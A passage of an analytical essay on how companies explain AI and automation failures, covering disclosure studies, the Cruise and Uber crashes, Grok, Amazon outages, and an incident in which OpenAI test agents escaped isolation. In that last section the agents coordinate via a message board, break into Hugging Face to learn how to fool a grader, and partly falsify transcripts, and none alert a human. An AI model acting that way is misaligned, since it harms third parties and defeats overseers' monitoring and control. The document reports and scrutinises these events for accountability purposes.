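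The search seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures, which suggests a miss rate of at most about 7%. The result also does not depend on a few large technology companies. Without the five companies with the most incidents, the share with no specific disclosure was still 92.5%.

But the study can't show that any company hid something it had to disclose. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors, and companies may have explained some of them on their websites or in earnings calls, which the search did not cover. The database relies on news coverage, so it misses failures that never became public. The matching also left out private companies, which accounted for 243 incidents. Seven disclosures are also too few to settle whether companies are more open about serious harm. Companies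 disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a larger set of 1,901 incidents and the looser test of whether a company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all. In half the cases, the company mentioned it neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

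Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose the harms that may cost them money. For example, a student's family can sue, but the public usually can't sue over the loss of some of its independent press. This explanation fits the data, though the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost those companies.

They also found that companies rarely changed their warnings much after an incident. When a company had already disclosed that type of risk, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. A warning that something "could" happen is still true after it has happened, but an investor who reads it will probably assume it hasn't.

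In their filings, companies reported 1.7% of the incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, likewise found that AI developers report too little. Anyone who judged AI safety from companies' own accounts would therefore rely on a small sample the companies chose.

### What did Cruise tell people after its 2023 crash?

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi and drove away. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

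The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise did next, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of its regulators. Early headlines had blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its leaders set out to correct the story. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters that it did not yet know was false, saying that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

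At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues on Slack that the car had moved again. The dragging came up at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, by which time senior members of the communications team knew it was wrong.

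Cruise also briefed its regulators and city officials that day. It planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | What Cruise left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that ended before the dragging, and the "complete stop" line | The dragging, even after a Forbes reporter asked about it on October 5 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that kept cutting out on October 3, and a full copy less than three hours after the meeting | The dragging, both in the meeting and in written reports on October 3 and 10 |
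| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video on October 3, with connection problems | Any clear spoken explanation of the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video on October 3, replayed several times, and confirmation that the car had moved with the woman underneath | Little of importance, though officials had to ask |
| CPUC | A phone call on October 3, then written answers and the full video on October 19 | The car's second movement in the call, and the dragging in the written answers |

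The staff who briefed NHTSA knew that the car's second movement mattered, and notes from their preparatory meeting call it the "biggest issue candidly". NHTSA's rules required a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. Some employees also read the rules as covering only the collision, but Quinn Emanuel rejected that interpretation.

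Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise's decision to send NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and its openness with city officials support this conclusion. But two interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting because the regulators had not noticed the dragging. One remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that at least one person in the meeting knew the regulators had missed something important and didn't tell them.

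The law firm that carried out the investigation was working for Cruise and GM. It did not interview the regulators, and its remit did not cover the safety of the cars. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that GM hoped the admission would help get its cars back on the roads. In a statement published with the findings, Cruise accepted all of them and noted that nine people, including key leaders, had left in December, and that the chief executive, the chief product officer and the head of communications had also left.

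This closely resembles the strategy Salancik and Meindl described, in which a company takes the blame and announces new management. Poor leadership was also a convenient explanation, since replacing executives is easier than proving that a car will always recognise a person trapped underneath it. Even so, the report is much more useful than a bare apology. Quinn Emanuel quoted the internal messages at length, including the most damaging ones, so a reader who rejects its conclusion about intent can argue from the same evidence.

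The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In January 2024 it offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle claims that it had withheld information, and the commission settled for $112,500 that June. In September NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission that goes well beyond what Quinn Emanuel had found ten months earlier.

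These three payments total about $2.1 million, less than half a percent of the $478 million that GM reported for Cruise's suspension and restructuring. Losing permission to operate and the trust of regulators cost the company far more than the fines.

### Who else has an interest in the cause?

Cruise's leaders were right that other people's accounts were also incomplete. The San Francisco Fire Department truthfully announced that rescuers had found a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle", but did not mention the Nissan. Robotaxis were already controversial in the city, and a driverless car running someone over makes a better headline and a better argument for critics than a hit-and-run by a human driver.

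A plaintiff's lawyer has reason to stress the part of a failure that a wealthy defendant controlled. The Nissan's driver had fled, while Cruise belonged to one of the world's largest carmakers, so a lawyer for the pedestrian would have gained little by dwelling on the Nissan. The dragging was still a serious harm, whoever pointed it out. Another robotaxi company would rather hear that Cruise's managers were at fault than that driverless cars in general cannot detect a person underneath them, because the second explanation threatens its own permits.

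Regulators have reputations to protect as well. The DMV maintained that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. If Cruise played the whole video, as Quinn Emanuel thought likely, some officials may have missed the dragging, the most important part, which would be embarrassing for an agency that licenses driverless cars. On October 16, a Cruise employee wrote to colleagues that a DMV official had privately said he believed Cruise had shown the full video but that the department had missed the end. The colleagues badly wanted to hear this, so the employee's message is not neutral either. Even if it is accurate, Cruise still had a duty to point out the dragging.

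The CPUC and Cruise had a similar dispute. A CPUC analyst swore that Cruise had not offered to show a video during the phone call on October 3, while the Cruise employee who made the call said that he had offered and the analyst had declined. Quinn Emanuel gave some weight to an internal comment from October 10 by a Cruise vice president, who wrote that the company had offered to show the video. The vice president had not made the call and worked for one of the parties, but wrote the comment more than seven weeks before the CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information.

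## Was the design at fault, or the way it was carried out?

When a company blames a failure on poor execution, it implies that the plan was sound. Researchers who evaluate social programmes have also had to tell bad plans from bad execution. Edward Suchman, in 1967, and Carol Weiss, in 1972, separated two reasons why a programme might not work: staff may not have put it into practice properly, or the theory behind it may have been wrong. Suppose a city offers free school breakfasts to raise exam results, and the results stay flat. If pupils ate breakfast every day, the theory was wrong, but if the kitchens rarely opened, nobody has learned whether breakfast helps.

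The exam results look the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to examine the steps in between. In the Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going*, Weiss recalled writing in a 1972 textbook that evaluators should use a programme's own assumptions as their framework. For the breakfasts, that means checking whether pupils ate them and whether they then concentrated better in class. Good results need the same scrutiny. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a blog post on Weiss's later work, gives the example of a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but not for the reasons its designers expected. An AI system's clean record may likewise be due to employees who catch its mistakes.

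For AI systems, a failed programme corresponds to an execution failure, which would not have happened if people had followed the plan. A failed theory corresponds to a design failure, which would have happened, or was to be expected, even if they had. A company can usually repair an execution failure and restart, for example by fixing a bug or retraining an employee. A design failure puts the whole approach in doubt, because a company that restarts with the same design and more careful staff should expect the same harm again, as should any other company that uses the design.

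### A two-step test

A reviewer can start by asking whether the failure would have happened even if everyone had followed the plan exactly. If so, the design was at fault. If not, the reviewer should ask whether ordinary staff under normal pressure would predictably make the same mistake. If they would, the design was still at fault, because it depended on people not making mistakes.

In the refund case, the shop lifted its £100 limit for a sale and relied on someone remembering to restore it afterwards. Nobody did, so the payment tool didn't block the £4,000 loss. The design was partly at fault, because people often forget to undo temporary changes. A limit that returned automatically when the sale ended would have avoided that risk.

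Hindsight makes failures look predictable, so the best evidence that a failure was predictable dates from before it happened. Scale also matters, because a mistake that is rare for one person can be routine across a large workforce. Suppose each employee who supervises a driverless car has a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous distraction on any shift. If 250 employees each work one shift a day, one of them will be dangerously distracted, on average, about once every four days.

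### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

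The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time.

The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

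The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. By the end of it, the car could not avoid the woman within Uber's limit on braking force, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

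The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would probably interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

The crash looks like an execution failure by the first question, because Uber's plan required the operator to watch the road. But most of the other things that went wrong were part of the plan.

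| What went wrong | Did anyone depart from Uber's plan? | What Uber changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watched her phone | Yes, Uber banned phone use | Each operator signs the phone policy, and a camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away |
| Managers rarely checked video of operators | Partly, as they made spot-checks but mostly after someone had reported a problem | The camera system also sends a report to a supervisor |
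| The software did not expect people to cross away from crossings | No, although Uber trained its operators to look out for them | The software expects this and keeps its record of a person's movements |
| The software delayed braking, then did not brake hard | No | It brakes at once, even if only to soften an impact |
| The Volvo's emergency braking was off | No | It stays on |
| The operator was alone | No, Uber had removed the second operator in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars | Two people ride in each car |

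Much of the evidence that Uber should have expected its operators to stop paying attention was available before the crash. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse at it when the system seldom fails, so a more reliable driving system makes its operator less watchful. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), Google's driverless car programme had decided by 2016 that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in an emergency.

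Uber also had its own evidence, having caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, treating each case as an individual's lapse. Midway through that period, it removed the second operator, who might have noticed a colleague looking at a phone.

Watching television for a whole trip is much worse than letting one's mind wander, and it is blameworthy by almost any standard. But the design could also have failed with a conscientious operator. Uber required operators to log unusual events on a tablet, which meant taking their eyes off the road, and someone who did so at the wrong moment might also have failed to see the woman. The death therefore resulted from a design failure that an execution failure set off. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the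 report that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

The NTSB still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. More than half of the 19 findings concern Uber's system or its management, but someone who read only the statement of probable cause would think the crash was a failure of execution.

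### The moral crumple zone

Public attention soon focused on the operator. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish calls this kind of outcome a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and, often, the people who designed it.

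One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports stressed the pilots' confusion. But the plane's warnings made the situation harder to understand. The stall alarm stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. It sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. Airbus also knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

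Elish thinks certification rules contribute to the problem. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

The person closest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned except from patients' reports of pain. If Elish is right about the timing, readers should be most sceptical of an account that blames an operator in the first few days.

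The Tempe operator is a less clear case than the Air France pilots. Elish applies the term to people with limited control, and wrote before the NTSB had established what the operator was looking at. The operator could have stopped the car if she had been watching the road. But she had no say in whether Uber gave her a partner or switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, and nobody who made those decisions faced charges.

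### Grok and Amazon

A company may blame an AI failure on an employee it never names. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

If reviewers had seen the change and rejected it, Grok would not have behaved this way, so the answer to the first question suggests an execution failure. But xAI had known since February that an employee could alter Grok's instructions without approval. That month Igor Babuschkin, one of its founders, blamed an employee for an unapproved change that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised new checks to prevent such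 changes, which amounts to a change of design.

In July Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said the problem was independent of the underlying language model. It said outdated code had, for about 16 hours, given Grok instructions that included matching the tone of the posts it answered and not being afraid to offend people.

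xAI's explanation suggests an execution failure, in which old code went live by mistake. But Grok appears to have done roughly what the instructions told it to do, and someone at xAI had written them. A model that will praise Hitler when told to match the tone of a post also has a weakness of its own, wherever the instruction came from. xAI was right about where the change occurred, but this doesn't show that the model was sound.

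Amazon's explanation of its outages in March 2026 raises a similar problem. Its retail website had four serious outages in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, says that an internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was prepared for. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the contributing factors in the briefing note also included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

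Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and described it as a user error that its systems allowed to do more damage than it should have.

It is hard to see how bad advice from an AI tool can be unrelated to AI. Amazon's best argument is that the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly. But someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or broken links, while an AI tool can present the same information in a confidently worded answer with no sign of its age.

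The engineer could presumably have prevented the outage by checking the advice. But engineers use these tools to save time, and checking every answer would use up much of the time saved. Company wikis are also often out of date, so it was predictable that a busy engineer would sooner or later act on a wrong answer. By Amazon's own account, its systems then let the error spread. On this evidence, the outage was probably a design failure, and by calling it "user error" Amazon puts the engineer in the moral crumple zone.

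Amazon's repairs addressed failures of both execution and design. It updated its guidance to engineers, which is a remedy for poor execution. According to Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, told staff that the company would also change the design by adding "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

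Amazon had faced a similar dispute over its cloud business, AWS, part of which was down for 13 hours in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. An AWS employee called such outages "entirely foreseeable", but Amazon rejects this account. The employee said this after the outage, so a written warning from before December would be much stronger evidence.

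### Can critics blame the design too readily?

Companies tend to blame failures on execution, but their critics can make the opposite mistake and treat every slip as proof of a bad design. For example, a critic could call the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026 a design failure, because programmers predictably write bugs and Anthropic's tests missed this one. By that standard, almost every software failure would be a design failure, and distinguishing design from execution would be useless.

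A fairer standard also depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how much it would cost to guard against it. A forgetful coding assistant mostly wastes people's time, and a company can reasonably accept an occasional bug like that. An operator who looks away from the road for five seconds can kill someone, and Uber had affordable safeguards. It had employed second operators until the autumn before the crash. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its own radars so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

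Critics may also condemn more than the evidence supports. The design that failed in Tempe was Uber's way of testing cars on public roads. The NTSB recommended requiring developers to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, but did not call for an end to such tests. Similarly, OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update exposed a gap in the company's release tests, but that doesn't prove user ratings have no place in training.

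### What would settle a disputed case?

The most direct evidence comes from running the system again with the lapse corrected and everything else unchanged. If the failure recurs, the design was at fault. If it disappears, the lapse was necessary for the failure, but the design may still have been too fragile. Investigators should therefore also test a changed design with the lapse left in place.

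Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. It ran 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber reran the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber's result is weaker evidence, because its engineers had improved that software after learning how the old version had failed. Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the company had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

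Either an attentive operator or the Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the death, so the reruns can't single out the operator's inattention or the disabled braking as the real cause. A more useful question is which safeguard Uber could have relied on. It could have kept emergency braking on in every car, but it had no way to keep every operator attentive.

A language model's answers vary, so investigators have to compare failure rates over many runs. For Grok's behaviour in July, they would also need to test the outdated code and an instruction in Grok's published system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. That instruction was in the prompt for about two days before xAI deleted it on July 8. xAI wrote that it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, but it published the instructions without the results.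 Investigators could measure how much each change contributed by comparing failure rates with the old code alone, the deleted line alone, both and neither.

Investigators can judge whether a lapse was predictable by counting how often people made the same mistake without causing harm. Uber's cameras filmed its operators. If managers had watched a random sample of 100 trips from before the crash and seen phone use in 30, the Tempe operator's behaviour clearly would not have been a freak event. If they had seen none, the true rate would probably have been below 3% of trips, although even 1% would mean phone use on about 500 of the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips along the Tempe route. Amazon could similarly check how often its engineers act on wrong answers from the AI tool, and whether the tool showed this engineer how old the wiki page was.

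Investigators can't tell whether the design or its execution was at fault unless they know what the plan was. A company that describes its plan only after a failure can claim that it included the step someone missed. For Grok's behaviour in May, a copy of xAI's review rules from before May 14 would show what they required, and the change log for the system prompt would show how often employees had ignored them.

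## What did outside investigators add to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which described what the agents did and how they reasoned, based on internal records that OpenAI let them study. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI models could be, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Readers had no such outside account of GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's decline.

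The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tasks without some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and now calls Internal Model 1. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

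### What did OpenAI's employees know before the break-in?

OpenAI meant these agents to work offline and alone. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied their software, and the notes grew into a message board. By the end of the month, agents had also found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI's report shows how much of this its employees saw.

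| Date | What OpenAI's employees saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Agent activity caused an outage, and responders found that agents had taken control of the software service and rebuilt it |
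| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 17 | A day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led responders to ExploitGym |
| July 20 | OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

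The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, after OpenAI had restarted the tests. OpenAI wrote that its incident response leaders had not been aware of the message board or understood what it meant. Yet responders had identified the board on June 27, about a week before the outage.

OpenAI did not explain why the on-call staff let that run continue. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contained almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. In a blameless review, the June 27 decision would be one of the first things to discuss.

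The responders worked out at the time what the agents were doing, so the alert does not just look clear in hindsight, though OpenAI did not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks. The responders may have let the run continue because they expected agents in a hacking test to try to hack things, or because they had no instructions for such a case. OpenAI's plan of action makes the second explanation more likely, because it promises to define which agent behaviour employees must escalate and who can halt a test. If OpenAI had no such rules in June, the on-call staff did not depart from any plan, and letting the run continue was a design failure.

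Mowshowitz calls the silence about the message board by far the biggest failure, and writes that teams ignored what they had seen and did not pass it on. The evidence shows only that the information did not reach the leaders, not whether anyone tried to pass it on.

OpenAI's wording on this point also varies. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Mowshowitz quotes a shorter companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), as saying that they "should have", which, unlike the first wording, admits a mistake.

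The July 19 alert came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own servers. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What did the outside researchers find?

The two reports of August 26 overlap less than their shared subject suggests.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
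| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | April to late July | June 26 to July 13, with almost all evidence from July 7 or later |
| Subject | The break-in, the safeguards that failed, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together |
| Evidence shown | A dated list of events, some statistics and charts of behaviour during training | Counts, agents' messages and reasoning, methods and known weaknesses |
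| Causes named | Impossible tasks, persistent models, messages between agents, behaviour that training had rewarded, and gaps in security | Impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about the scoring, and very many agents running at once |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in the period they studied, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ruined their own chances of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

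OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents that joined the attack were hoping to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the board, about two days before they got into Hugging Face. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so an agent could have passed by handing in the answer it already had.

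If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the risk by blocking access to the answers. But an agent that wants to look honest to a grader has a motive to deceive in any test where it expects someone to check its work.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. It judged the scorer the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these judgements carefully. The timing is stronger evidence, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's companion post also describes the mistaken belief about the scorer, which the technical report barely mentions.

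Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and refused to join. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human and none did.

According to both reports, the agents mostly tried to deceive automated checks and seldom people. The reports conflict on whether agents managed to falsify the records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of their transcripts.

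OpenAI reviewed the researchers' full report and sent its final edits two days before publication. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but did not publish what CrowdStrike checked or concluded.

Hugging Face analysed the break-in itself and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues relied partly on Hugging Face's timeline for the technical details. A victim's records are especially useful because the company responsible for the failure does not control them, but few people who receive a bad answer from a chatbot have any like them.

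### On whose terms did the researchers work?

On July 29, the researchers and OpenAI agreed to look into seven questions about the agents. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

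OpenAI also set the start date at June 26, because a model first gained administrator control of the software service that day, and the end date at July 13, because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. Those dates suit an account of the break-in, but they leave out the sighting in late May and the training runs in which agents first used message boards. They also leave out the rest of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which ended on July 19 and involved a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release. The June 27 decision fell within the dates, but none of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's employees.

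OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later received about 200 more. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the researchers back for two days in early August. They took a random sample of messages and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI ran a larger check and found that the selected transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the researchers back for another two days and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. By then the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, and they could trace 99 of a new sample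 of 100 messages to an agent in that collection.

The four extra days changed the report substantially. The researchers learned only on the last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts. If the researchers had published after two days, readers would have had an outside report based mostly on evidence OpenAI had picked, and nobody would have known how much was missing.

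METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked them with curly brackets. Some paraphrases contain guesses because the original text was hard to interpret, and readers cannot check those guesses against the agents' words.

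At the top of the report, the researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Readers can therefore see where important material is missing, but not what it was. Some of the missing material concerns how OpenAI had trained and used Internal Model 1, which matters a great deal for the dispute over the cause.

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Few authors admit to this kind of pressure. It favours leniency, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI deserve somewhat more trust than the reassuring ones.

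Some commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* thought the investigation's terms were much too restrictive. One objected to the small team, the narrow dates and the lack of access to the main model. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the researchers next time. This commenter praised the researchers but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while severely limiting it.

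Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that he gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records.

Another LessWrong reader defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the researchers return twice when their first access proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues were grateful for this and wrote that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts within days of agreeing to the investigation, while its own inquiry was still under way, and helped to show that its first selection had been incomplete. A company that wanted only a favourable report would have had little reason to do that. But other companies may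 copy the restrictions along with the openness, and could cite this case to justify choosing the dates or limiting quotations.

### Weak security or bad training?

OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also stressed that its public products have safeguards that the tests lacked. On this view, better isolation and monitoring would prevent most such incidents.

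OpenAI offered two experimental results in support. In a new evaluation, giving a model the system prompt and surrounding software of a public product could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

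Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after learning what had gone wrong and using the incident to improve its monitoring for this behaviour. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash with improved software had the same weakness. OpenAI also did not name the model it used in the new evaluation or say how many trials it ran.

Even a 100-fold reduction may leave a risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction had applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained. They would have had fewer discoveries to share and might well have failed. But a single agent found the exposed passwords that the group used and made the first breach at Hugging Face.

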